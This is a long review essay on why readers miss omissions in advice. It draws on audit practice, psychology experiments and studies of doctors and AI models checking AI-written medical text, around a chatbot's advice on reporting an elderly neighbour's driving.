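Later work by others supports the finding but suggests the effect is smaller than it first appeared. In five experiments with more than 2,300 people, Plantinga and colleagues (2018) found that reminders reduced willingness to buy about equally among rich and poor participants. A 2023 meta-analysis by Maguire, Persson and Tinghög also found the effect across many experiments, though it was small on average.

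Everyone knows that they can spend money on something else, so a few words were enough to remind them of that option. A voluntary driving assessment is different, because the user may never have heard of one. People's tendency to concentrate on the option in the question carries over better. Frederick and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which people could ask anything they liked before deciding whether to see a film in a foreign city. Nearly all their questions were about the film, and hardly any were about what else they might do there. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot "Should I report him?" invites an answer about reporting, and she will probably judge the answer by how well it discusses reporting.

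### Asking "What could I do?"

Changing the question may help. People who face a dilemma between two conflicting moral claims tend to ask themselves "What should I do?" *Does "Could" Lead to Good?* (Zhang, Gino and Margolis, 2018) found that prompting them to ask "What could I do?" helped them come up with solutions that respect both claims or remove the conflict, instead of sacrificing one claim to the other.

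The driving assessment is a solution of this kind. It protects other road users if the neighbour is no longer safe to drive, and lets him and his wife keep the car if he is still safe. The obvious answers to "Should I report him?" are yes and no. Asking "What could I do about his driving?" also allows for the assessment.

The result needs independent replication. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct in papers other than the one on "could". She denies the misconduct.

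Bond and colleagues provide indirect support, having found that people can add a good deal to their lists at a second attempt. But their students added almost nothing when the prompt merely invited them to look again. If "could" works, it may be because it changes what people are looking for. It also has a drawback, since some of the options it brings up are ways of dodging an obligation. The user could send the neighbour an anonymous letter, which would spare her an awkward conversation but break her promise to speak to him first. She would still need to ask which option she should choose.

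### Whether people judge an answer by how well it hangs together

People may judge an answer by how well its parts fit together, which could explain many of these results. If they do, leaving out an awkward fact will make the answer seem better. The chatbot's case for reporting the neighbour is tidy because the chatbot says that family and taxis can make up for some of his lost independence. That reassurance looks less convincing once we consider the disabled wife.

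Brenner and colleagues favour a similar explanation for their confidence results. They cite experiments by Peterson and Pitz in which people predicted how many games baseball teams would win. Learning that a team had good pitching but poor hitting generally made people less sure of their predictions than learning only one of these facts. The school experiment also fits this explanation, since people were more confident when they had three arguments on one side than when they had three on each.

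However, the people who read half the article had some reason to be more confident. Three good arguments for merging and none against do favour merging if readers have no reason to suspect that there are other arguments. The lawsuit experiments are better evidence of a mistake because the students knew that one side was missing, but the effect on their confidence was less than one vote in twenty.

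A longer story sometimes inspires more confidence than a shorter one. In a 1965 study by Oskamp that Brenner and colleagues discuss, people became more confident as they received more information about a case, although their accuracy hardly changed. The new information mostly agreed with the old. Confidence seems to depend on whether the parts agree, and a long answer can be as one-sided as a short one. Brenner and colleagues also mention studies in which people thought less of things when the descriptions were incomplete, so a gap can sometimes count against an answer.

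Adding a reason on the same side can even weaken a case. Brown University (2011) describes research by its psychologists Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman on the "weak evidence effect", in which people given one weak piece of evidence for a prediction may consider the prediction less likely than people given no evidence. In one example, the prediction was that at least a fifth of the US car fleet would be hybrid or electric by 2025, and the evidence was a $250 tax credit for buying such a car. A simple preference for consistency wouldn't explain the effect, because the weak reason doesn't contradict anything. People who read about the tax credit perhaps judged the prediction by that reason alone and forgot that there could be better ones.

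Coherence explains even less about fault trees, forgotten aims and leftover money. Removing the ignition from a diagram doesn't make the battery and the fuel system fit together any better, and the students who forgot why they had chosen a business school weren't protecting a coherent story. A simpler explanation is that people work with whatever is in front of them and stop when they seem to have enough. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, similarly proposed that people explaining an event look for causes until they have a sufficient set, then ignore or dismiss the rest. The tendency diminished when participants were more motivated and the researchers confronted them with what they were doing, much as the students in the internship experiment added more aims after a warning.

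The two explanations lead to different predictions about moral advice. If readers judge by coherence, leaving the wife out of a complete answer should make them more confident that the user ought to report the neighbour, whereas leaving out a reason to report, such as the danger to other road users, should make them less confident. If readers stop looking once they have enough reasons, leaving out the wife should make little difference to their confidence as long as the remaining reasons seem sufficient. The remedy for readers who judge by coherence would be to show them the strongest point against the case, while readers who stop too early would mainly need a reason to keep looking.

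## How auditors test for what is missing from the books

Auditors routinely check for omissions. A company can make itself look healthier by recording sales that never happened or by leaving out debts. An auditor who examined only the entries in the books might catch the invented sales, but she would never find the missing debts. Auditors therefore test for the two problems separately, and researchers have studied how well they do it.

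### Existence and completeness

When managers publish a company's accounts, they implicitly make several claims about them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines these claims in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. Two of these are existence, the claim that everything recorded in the books is real, and completeness, the claim that everything that belongs in the books is recorded there.

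In vouching, which tests existence, an auditor picks entries from the ledger (the company's record of its transactions) and looks for a document that supports each one. In tracing, which tests completeness, she picks documents, such as the delivery notes that travel with goods to the customer, and looks for each one in the ledger.

| | Vouching | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | What is recorded is real | What is real is recorded |
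| Starts from | The ledger | Delivery notes and other documents |
| Looks for | A document behind each entry | An entry for each document |
| Can find | Sales that never happened | Sales that nobody recorded |

In *AS 2315*, its standard on sampling, the PCAOB warns that auditors cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents if they suspect unrecorded sales. The UK's Financial Reporting Council makes the same point about the "direction of testing" in *ISA (UK) 500* (2020). In its example, checking the recorded debts to suppliers won't reveal an unrecorded one, but checking payments made after the year-end might. If the company pays a supplier in January for goods that arrived in December, the debt belonged in the December accounts.

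Australia's standard-setter gives similar guidance in *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, where auditors testing completeness start from the items they expect the accounts to include. The British and Australian standards are versions of standards issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which is now revising its own standards. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would put more emphasis on the purpose of each audit procedure. The consultation closes on December 15, 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final text.

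### Ten missing deliveries

Suppose a wholesaler made 200 deliveries in December, but its staff forgot to enter 10 of them, so the ledger shows 190 sales. An auditor vouches 40 of these sales and finds a delivery note for each. She could vouch all 190 and still find no errors, because the 10 missing deliveries are not among them.

If she instead picks 40 of the 200 delivery notes at random and traces them to the ledger, she has about a 90% chance of finding at least one unrecorded delivery. The chance that the first note has an entry is 190/200. If it does, the chance for the second is 189/199, and so on down to 151/161 for the fortieth. Multiplying the 40 fractions gives about 0.10, the chance that all 40 notes have entries.

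| What the auditor checks | Chance of finding an unrecorded delivery |
|---|---|
| 40 ledger entries | 0% |
| All 190 ledger entries | 0% |
| 20 delivery notes | 66% |
| 40 delivery notes | 90% |
| All 200 delivery notes | 100% |

On average, the 40 notes would include two unrecorded deliveries. If she found two, she could estimate that 5% of all deliveries, or 10 out of 200, were missing. The Australian guidance adds that an auditor cannot assume that an error she finds is isolated. A user who notices that a chatbot has left out one person likewise has some reason to look for others.

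A clean sample is less reassuring when few items are missing. If the staff had forgotten to record only one of the 200 deliveries, tracing 40 notes would find it just 20% of the time. An auditor may not mind, because one missing delivery rarely makes the accounts misleading. But in moral advice, a single missing person can change what the user ought to do. The list of people affected by an ordinary decision is short enough to check in full.

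Tracing can also produce false alarms. A delivery note might have no matching sale because the wholesaler was replacing faulty goods free of charge. The PCAOB treats the risk of rejecting a correct balance mainly as a matter of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily lead the auditor to the correct conclusion. Accepting a false balance is worse, because she then has no particular reason to keep looking.

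### Tracing in the neighbour case

Checking each sentence of the chatbot's answer about the elderly neighbour is vouching, and the answer will pass. To trace instead, the user would list who is affected, what she has promised and what she could do before reading the answer, then look for each item in it. She could also have an AI model write the list. If the list includes the neighbour's disabled wife, the user can easily see that the answer leaves the wife out.

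The user could also trace from her own message, but that would not reveal anyone she forgot to mention. Auditors face the same difficulty with a company's internal records. Tracing from a stack of delivery notes, for example, can miss deliveries whose notes were lost. The PCAOB requires auditors who rely on such records to test them for completeness too, or to test the company's controls over them.

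The 90% figure also depends on picking the notes at random. Under the PCAOB's rule, every item should have a chance of being selected. If the 10 missing deliveries all came from a second warehouse and the auditor picked notes only from the first, she would find none of them however many she checked. People who list stakeholders from memory have a similar problem, because they start with whoever comes to mind and may have almost no chance of reaching the rest. If a user tends to overlook the same kinds of people as the chatbot does, her list will be least helpful for finding the people it left out.

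Even so, some experimental evidence supports writing the list first. In *The effects of group affiliation and expectation formation on judgment skepticism*, forming expectations before reviewing the previous year's audit work made people disagree with that work more, but did not change how confident they were. More disagreement is not necessarily better judgement, but reviewers can't find an omission in an answer without disagreeing with it.

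### Testing in the wrong direction

Tracing is simple in principle, but auditors often get it wrong. In a December 2023 update on completeness, ACCA, a professional body for accountants, listed common faults from its reviews of audits. Some auditors tested whether all sales were recorded by drawing their samples from the ledger. Others tested debts to suppliers by checking the recorded ones against invoices. Some checked only that invoice numbers ran in sequence, which, according to ACCA, effectively confirms only that the accounting system can number invoices in order.

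Another fault on the list was treating an item as low risk because its recorded value was small. If a company reports that it owes suppliers only $5,000, the figure may be small because somebody left out a debt of $500,000. Similarly, a reviewer might skip over the chatbot's passing remark about family and taxis, although the most serious omission in the answer concerns the neighbour's family.

ACCA gives no figures for how often these faults occur. In *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?*, Mauldin and Wolfe (2014) measured a similar mistake in an experiment with 81 audit seniors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Audit seniors are fairly junior, but they carry out nearly every step of an audit.

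The case concerned a company that builds production systems under contracts lasting a year or more. Such a company records revenue as the work progresses, based on the share of the estimated total cost it has already spent. Suppose it has a $10 million contract, has spent $3 million and expects to spend another $3 million. It is halfway through, so it records $5 million of revenue. If the managers have left out $1.5 million of future costs, the work is only 40% done and the company should have recorded $4 million.

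The seniors learned that a weakness in the company's controls had led to omissions like this. They had planned to test the revenue by reviewing the managers' calculations. Reviewing more of those calculations would not help, because the missing costs weren't in any of them, but 33% of the seniors judged that a larger sample would be enough. Some had seen reassuring results from the planned test, in which the calculations matched the accounts. On average, this made no difference to their choice.

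People other than auditors make this mistake too. In one of the experiments by Soll (1999) that Mauldin and Wolfe cite, just over 20% of people did more testing with a source of evidence after learning that it was biased. Some of them reasoned that sticking with one source kept everything else constant. Similarly, a user who suspects that a chatbot's answer is incomplete might ask it to double-check everything it wrote, which only examines more of the same answer.

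The seniors also chose a replacement for the flawed test. For some of them, the missing information was in documents that outsiders had prepared, and 54% of this group chose the efficient solution, which was to correct the estimate using those documents. For the rest, the managers had failed to include a judgement of their own. Outside documents were unlikely to contain it, so the better test was for the auditor to make an independent estimate, but 63% of this group chose the documents. Mauldin and Wolfe had predicted this, reasoning that examining documents is the most common audit test and so the first to come to mind.

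The second group's problem resembles moral advice more closely than the missing deliveries do. If the user's message doesn't mention the wife, rereading it won't show that she is missing. To get the equivalent of an independent estimate, the user could work out her own answer or ask a friend who knows the street, then compare that answer with the chatbot's.

### Reviewing a colleague's file

Managers and partners also review the working papers in which seniors record their tests and findings. A partner who relies on these papers is in much the same position as someone reading a chatbot's answer, because neither reader chose what to include.

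In *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998), audit seniors decided whether they had substantial doubts about a company's ability to stay in business, and then documented the evidence. Partners made the final decision from the file. The seniors' decisions biased which evidence they later recognised, and the order in which they arranged the evidence affected what the partners decided. In *The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation*, Ricchiute (1999) found that seniors tended to document evidence that fitted their conclusion and that partners tended to follow the seniors.

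The seniors may not have meant to mislead anyone. A person who has concluded that a company will survive may remember the new contract better than the overdue loan. The partner can then check every item in the file and find it accurate. A chatbot's answer may be similarly selective if it mostly gives reasons for its recommendation. But a partner can open the company's records or question the senior, who was there, while the chatbot has only what the user told it about the street.

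Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, found a drawback to fuller files. They gave auditors a case based on a real company that had experienced fraud and asked how well its control environment, the general attitude to rules and oversight within a company, would prevent fraud. One group wrote memos giving evidence for their conclusion. Another gave the important evidence on both sides. A third did the same for each component of the control environment separately.

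The component memos contained the most evidence, but their writers viewed the company most favorably. The type of memo also affected the reviewing auditors' judgements. Agoglia and colleagues suggest that going through every component draws attention to more of the company's strengths, since even a company with fraud can have more strengths than weaknesses. For example, a memo listing thirty strengths and six weaknesses looks more reassuring than one listing three of each, even though it reports twice as many weaknesses.

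Asking a chatbot for a longer answer may not fix the effect of an omission. A list of 25 considerations may include the wife, but the user could give her less weight than if she were one of four, and might still decide as if the answer had left her out.

Experience seems to help reviewers with this problem. *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses*, a follow-up by Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis, paired each auditor who wrote up a case with another who reviewed the write-up. Both then rated how likely each of ten fraud risk factors was to be a problem. Auditors who wrote component memos were again worse at identifying the weaknesses, but reviewers with more experience assessing fraud risk compensated for this better than those with less.

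An experienced reviewer presumably has a better idea of what a file on such a company ought to contain. Most users have no comparable experience of the dilemmas they bring to a chatbot. The woman with the dangerous neighbour, for example, may never have had to decide whether to report someone before.

Other research gives reasons not to rely too much on reviewers. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (Harding, Hughes and Trotman, 2005) found that reviewers were overconfident in their judgements about errors in working papers, with no difference between seniors and more junior staff. In another experiment, described by Bloomberg BNA, 119 managers and senior managers reviewed a colleague's judgements about a company's inventory. Their recommendations depended partly on whether they had heard that this colleague found the company's controller "extremely pleasant" or "extremely unpleasant,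 arrogant and condescending". In Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases*, Hoffman, one of the researchers, advises reviewers to consider what their colleague would probably have concluded from the evidence alone. A user who has fallen out with her neighbour over a hedge could similarly ask herself what she would conclude from the facts alone.

All these experiments involved files that people had written. They don't show how well auditors notice what is missing from a file that an AI model drafted, which would be a closer parallel to reviewing AI advice. The IAASB's proposed revisions include guidance on the appropriate use of technology in audits, though they set out general principles instead of rules for particular tools. AI tools could make sampling unnecessary by comparing every delivery note with the ledger, but a tool that instead checked every ledger entry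 would still find none of the ten missing deliveries.

### Fraud checklists

Auditors can't trace a fraud back to a delivery note, so they have long used lists of warning signs, or red flags, such as managers under pressure to meet a profit target. Such a list is a written standard of completeness. It ought to stop an auditor from forgetting to consider something, but the evidence that it helps is mixed.

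*The efficacy of a red flags questionnaire for assessing the possibility of fraud* (Pincus, 1989) compared auditors who used a questionnaire with auditors who did not. Those with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform range of warning signs. But when the case involved a real fraud, they rated the risk of fraud lower than the other auditors did. Asare and Wright (2004) also found, in a case of real fraud, that auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk lower than those without one. Auditors who received a standard programme of tests designed less effective tests than those who started from scratch.

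There are at least two possible explanations. One, which Agoglia and colleagues give for the component memos, is that each warning sign counts for less as the auditor considers more of them, and most items on a long list will look fine. The other is that a list narrows attention, so an auditor who has answered every question may feel finished even if the company's fraud is of a kind the list omits. ACCA's reviewers made a related complaint, that some auditors relied so heavily on their firm's manual that they stopped using their own judgement.

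Asare and Wright tested only a fraud case, with no honest company for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether auditors without a checklist were better at detecting fraud or just more suspicious in general. Pincus also included a case without fraud, and the questionnaire made little difference in that case. This counts against the idea that auditors without a questionnaire are just more suspicious.

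The auditors in these experiments also had a harder task than someone reviewing moral advice. They had to combine many warning signs into one rating of risk, so a dozen reassuring answers could outweigh an alarming one. A user who goes through a list of possible stakeholders only has to decide, for each, whether the advice has left out someone who matters. Finding that a decision affects no children doesn't make its effect on a disabled woman matter less. The risk that the user will stop thinking at the end of the list applies more directly to moral advice, because a general list is unlikely to mention an informal promise she made to a neighbour.

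According to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), the latest rules on fraud require auditors to stay alert throughout the audit for risk factors they had not identified before. Auditors must also design their tests without favouring evidence that supports managers' claims over evidence that contradicts them, and must "stand back" and consider the evidence again. Audit teams also brainstorm about possible frauds while planning their work, and *Group judgment and decision making in auditing* (Trotman, Bauer and Humphreys, 2015) reviews experiments on how to do this well.

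### When there is no delivery note

Tracing works because deliveries produce paperwork. Even when a company has kept no delivery notes, an auditor can often find other evidence. ACCA suggests working out sales from the goods that left the warehouse, and watching the client log in to online banking to find accounts that nobody has mentioned. An unpaid supplier will also usually send a reminder, even if the debt is not in the ledger.

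A forgotten stakeholder may leave no such trace. If the user saw the neighbour lifting a wheelchair into the car, that was a trace of the wife, but the user would have to remember it and realise what it meant. The promise exists only in two people's memories. Unlike the unpaid supplier, the wife won't send a reminder, because she doesn't know anyone has asked a chatbot about her husband's driving.

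Auditors also have rules that settle what belongs in the books. Once the wholesaler has delivered goods and the customer owes money for them, competent auditors will rarely disagree that the sale should be recorded. Moral advisers, even careful ones, might well disagree about whether an answer should have mentioned the friend the neighbour drives to chess.

Missing options are even harder to trace. Accounts mostly record things that have happened, but nobody has arranged the voluntary driving assessment. The user could go through every fact about her neighbour, his wife and the car without coming across that option.

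## Doctors reviewing AI drafts and treatment plans

Auditors mostly check records of past events. Doctors also review proposals about what to do next, so they have to notice missing options, such as a test nobody has suggested. AI systems now draft many of these proposals, and researchers have begun to measure how often doctors catch the omissions.

### Events that the aid did not announce

In research on automation, a person makes an "omission error" when she fails to respond to a problem because an automated aid did not alert her to it, and a "commission error" when she follows the aid's wrong instruction. Both are mistakes by the person, whereas an omission in moral advice is a gap in the answer. Such a gap can lead to an omission error, as when the chatbot's answer leaves out the neighbour's disabled wife and the user then overlooks her too.

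The best-known experiment is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Some had only the gauges, while others also had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right. The computer was usually right, but it failed to announce a few events. Students without the computer responded to 97% of those events, compared with only 59% for students with it.

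Both groups could see the gauges, so the students with the computer had lost no information. They had apparently come to rely on it to tell them when to look. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report her neighbour might likewise stop thinking about who else is affected, even if she would have thought of the neighbour's wife on her own. Nobody seems to have tested this with moral advice. The students also had an easier task than she does, because a gauge showed every event that the computer missed.

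The students followed about 65% of the computer's instructions that contradicted the gauges. They were worse at rejecting these wrong instructions than at noticing events that the computer did not announce. This is early evidence against the view that people always find omissions harder to catch than errors. But an instruction in a flight task puts people under pressure to act, which a false sentence in a written answer may not do.

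### Four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area each review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts were faulty. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

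Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four faults. One draft had a typing error in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Going by these descriptions, two drafts contained false information and two omitted an urgent warning, though the last also gave a misleading explanation.

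For each faulty draft, at least 65% of the doctors missed the fault, but only 35% to 45% sent the draft without any edits. So at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the fault in. A user who rewrites a chatbot's answer in her own words may similarly feel she has checked it.

The doctors seem to have caught omissions and false statements about equally often. Five of the 20 caught the missed ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught any one of the other faults. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, put the detection rate at about a quarter to a third for both. They suggest that people, unlike the AI models they tested as reviewers, miss omissions no more often than other errors, but call the comparison indicative only.

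The experiment is weak evidence because it had only about two drafts of each kind. With 20 doctors, that gives about 40 judgements on omissions and 40 on false statements. Even if those judgements were independent, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points in how often doctors catch each kind of fault. The choice of faults matters even more. A misspelled medicine is easy to read past, and ketoacidosis is an emergency that doctors learn to look for. With a more glaring false statement or a less well-known emergency, the doctors might have done much better on one kind than on the other.

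Careless reading could also hide a difference. Suppose that 40% of the doctors barely read a draft and catch nothing, while the rest catch 60% of false statements and 45% of omissions. The overall rates would be 36% and 27%, so the 15-point gap among careful readers would shrink to 9 points across all the doctors.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Medical Economics also lists confirmation bias and a tendency to overlook other diagnoses when the AI's answer seems plausible. A chatbot's moral advice may cause the same problem, since a user who has checked several sentences and found them true has little reason to be suspicious.

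The doctors had two advantages over most people who ask for moral advice: they had medical training, and they could compare the draft with the patient's own message. A user would have similar advantages if she had mentioned the wife in her question and knew from long experience that other people often depend on an old man's car. However, the doctors had 18 messages to get through, and the patients were not real. The woman with the dangerous neighbour has only one decision to make, and its consequences will affect her.

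### Checking a summary against the record

Doctors do somewhat better when their task is to look for omissions. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed AI-written summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the full source beside them. They highlighted anything important in the source that the summary lacked, then edited the summary. In the 38 reviews they did without help from software, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took about 11 minutes per review.

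The three doctors varied widely around that average, finding 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. All three co-wrote the paper, so they knew more about omissions than an ordinary doctor. With so few people, the 50% figure is weak evidence about doctors in general. But the results do show that a professional can miss most omissions even when she has the complete record and knows to look for them.

The figure also depends on who decides what the summary should have included. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had marked which sentences in the source were important, using a human-written summary as a guide. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of these were omissions by GPT-5's standard. Some of the other 85% were probably false alarms, but others may have been reasonable disagreements about what matters.

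Doctors also disagree with one another about what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84, or about half. For the omissions that a rival program suggested, the figures were 3.32 and 0.68, or about a fifth. These doctors had similar training and were judging the same kind of document, whereas people judging moral advice would have less in common.

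In another 37 reviews, software highlighted sentences that the summary might have omitted. The clinicians then found 60% of the omissions themselves, although the improvement could be due to chance. Bedi and colleagues also report 79%, which counts every omission that either the clinician or the software highlighted. This measure is generous, because the clinicians highlighted only about half of the sentences that the software had flagged. Editing reduced the rate of omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without the software's help, so pointing out an omission to a reviewer doesn't guarantee that she will restore the missing material.

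### Whether people miss omissions more often than false statements

Many researchers expect omissions to be harder to catch. In *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) say omissions may be particularly difficult to identify because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. This fits the laboratory experiments with missing triangles and plain circles. But the review gives no detection rates for the two kinds of error, and the few studies that report them show no consistent difference.

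| Reviewers | Omissions caught | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a flight aid | 59% | About 35% (wrong instructions) |
| 20 doctors reading draft messages | A quarter to a third | A quarter to a third (false statements) |
| Three clinicians checking summaries | 50% | 47% (unsupported sentences) |
| Two trainee radiologists | 25% and 50% | 52% and 53% (all errors, including omissions) |

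The third row compares two different measures. Bedi and colleagues counted the omissions that clinicians highlighted, but for unsupported sentences they counted what the clinicians deleted or rewrote. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, so some false sentences must have disappeared without anyone noticing they were false. By contrast, the clinicians had explicit instructions to highlight omissions, which probably helped them find more.

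The last row comes from Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. They planted errors in Chinese emergency radiology reports and asked radiologists to find them. One of the two trainees caught a much smaller share of omissions than of errors overall, while the other did about equally well on both. Both trainees caught only 33% of a mixed group of errors that included wrong dates and units.

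Shen and colleagues also define omission more broadly than other researchers. One of their examples is a report that says "fracture" where it should say "no fracture". Leaving out the "no" makes the statement false, so a radiologist could catch the error by checking what the report says. In another, the report describes thickened sinuses but concludes that the study is normal. A careful reader can spot that contradiction from the text alone.

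The studies are small, and their reviewers ranged from students to doctors. Together they give little evidence that people are much worse at catching omissions than errors, but they can't rule out a moderate difference. Reviewers did poorly at both, catching only a quarter to a half of omissions and missing false statements about as often.

In all four cases, the reviewers could find the omission by comparing the text with a gauge, a patient's message, a medical record or another part of the report. A user whose message never mentioned the neighbour's wife has nothing like that to compare the advice with. The user could catch a false claim about the law by looking it up, but nothing would prompt her to consider the wife. None of these studies tested that kind of omission, which is probably the kind people are most likely to miss.

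### What AI treatment plans leave out

A treatment plan is closer to moral advice than a clinical note is, because it recommends what to do rather than recording what happened. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how much harm such plans could do. The 2026 version has 100 cases based on real questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, and 1,000 variations on those cases.

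To build the list for each case, the researchers asked eight AI models for both good and bad recommendations. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions across the 100 cases. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a commission error. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated the potential harm as severe.

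In a simplified example from the paper, a patient has an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. A good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to seek further help. Prescribing opioids would be a commission error. A plan that recommends only the antibiotic contains no bad recommendation, but it has two omissions, the test and the advice.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent general and medical AI models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues consider this pattern especially dangerous because "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

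The figure partly reflects strict grading. An AI model compared each plan with the doctors' list, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often counted implied steps as omitted. For example, a plan might say "start treatment for a urinary tract infection" and leave the doctor to infer the urine test. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which the systems may not have treated as part of the task, even when instructed to answer comprehensively. Wu and colleagues say it may be more appropriate to blame a doctor who follows the plan blindly than to call these omissions the model's errors.

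The AI grader agreed with doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with one another, so the strictness seems to come from the standard rather than from careless grading. Whether the standard is too strict depends on who reads the plan. An experienced doctor will order the urine test anyway, but a patient who asks a chatbot directly may not know that she needs one. People who receive moral advice are usually in the patient's position. "Deal with this sensitively" may imply speaking to the neighbour first, but a user in a hurry could take it to mean writing a polite report.

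The count could also be too low, because the possible actions came from eight AI models and no plan could lose marks for omitting a useful step that all eight had overlooked. Specialists had reviewed the cases and added some missing recommendations, which may have filled some of these gaps. MoReBench's Himalayan rubric, written by philosophers, had the same problem, since it left out what the sick climber wanted.

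Omissions don't account for most serious errors in every kind of medical text. They are the most common errors in AI-written clinical notes. Fox and colleagues report that they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three published audits. But O'Kane and colleagues describe research in which only 16.7% of omissions from notes could have caused major harm, compared with 44% of invented sentences. A note can leave out small talk without hurting anyone, whereas an invented diagnosis may lead to the wrong treatment. In a treatment plan, a missing step can mean that nobody treats the problem.

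People also leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which nurses did not write down about half of the patient problems they had discussed. They also report that, in a direct comparison, AI omitted less from its notes than clinicians did but added more irrelevant or invented material. Wu and colleagues compared AI treatment advice with that of an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. This adviser risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI model they evaluated. A chatbot that overlooks the driving assessment may still be better for the user than no advice.

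### Good suggestions that doctors left out

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study to test whether AI helps doctors write better plans. In it, 101 practising doctors from general fields such as family, internal and emergency medicine each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases, they could use the internet and reference works but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use anything they liked. The researchers scored the plans against the same lists, giving marks for good actions and penalties for bad ones.

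Doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI. Some doctors with access didn't use it, and the difference in plan quality was larger between those who used AI and those who didn't. This second comparison is less reliable, because doctors who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or had different cases. Even with AI, the doctors scored below the leading AI systems working alone.

One reason is that doctors often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. The researchers found many such omissions when they compared the chats with the final plans in 222 cases, involving 72 doctors. They also found good actions that the doctors had included but GPT-5.4 had not suggested.

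In the first finding, the suggestion was on the screen, so the doctor didn't have to notice that something was missing. A doctor might have disagreed with it, forgotten it or thought it too obvious to write down. Under the strict grading, a doctor who intended to tell the patient when to come back would still lose marks for not writing it in the plan. The study can't separate these reasons, so it doesn't show how often doctors rejected good advice by mistake.

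The second finding is more encouraging, because it shows that doctors can supply what an AI system leaves out. But it doesn't measure how often they notice an omission. A doctor who added a blood test may have noticed that GPT-5.4 hadn't mentioned it, or she may have planned to order it before she opened the chat, in which case she may never have checked the AI's answer for gaps.

Wu and colleagues calculated how the doctors' plans would have scored if they had included every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave. These combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' actual plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone. Bad recommendations lower the score, so longer plans don't automatically score higher. The doctors and GPT-5.4 therefore seem to have missed partly different things. The doctors who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not write better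 plans.

The woman with the dangerous neighbour could benefit from combining lists in the same way, since she knows about the promise and a chatbot may suggest voluntary driving assessments. But she should go back through the chatbot's suggestions before acting, because the doctors' plans show how easy it is to leave out a good one.

However, she can't adopt everything on both lists, the way the doctors could have in the calculation. A blood test, a prescription and a follow-up appointment usually fit into one plan, but she can't both report the neighbour today and give him a month to take an assessment. Combining the lists would give her more people and reasons to consider, but she would still have to choose between the options.

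## AI models as reviewers of what is missing

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice have no professional to check the answer, but they could easily ask a second AI model to do it. Unlike busy doctors, models don't get tired or skim, but it is less clear whether they can notice an omission.

### Finding the missing line

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on about the easiest version of noticing what is missing. Each model received a complete document and a copy with roughly a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. A short program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions.

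Models from early 2025 could not reliably identify which lines had been removed from a text. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both overlooking removed lines and wrongly listing lines as missing. No model scored above 40 on code. The researchers also tested three models on finding inserted lines. These models scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code, compared with between 30 and 74 on poems with lines removed. The comparison is a little unfair, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem even to someone who had never seen the original.

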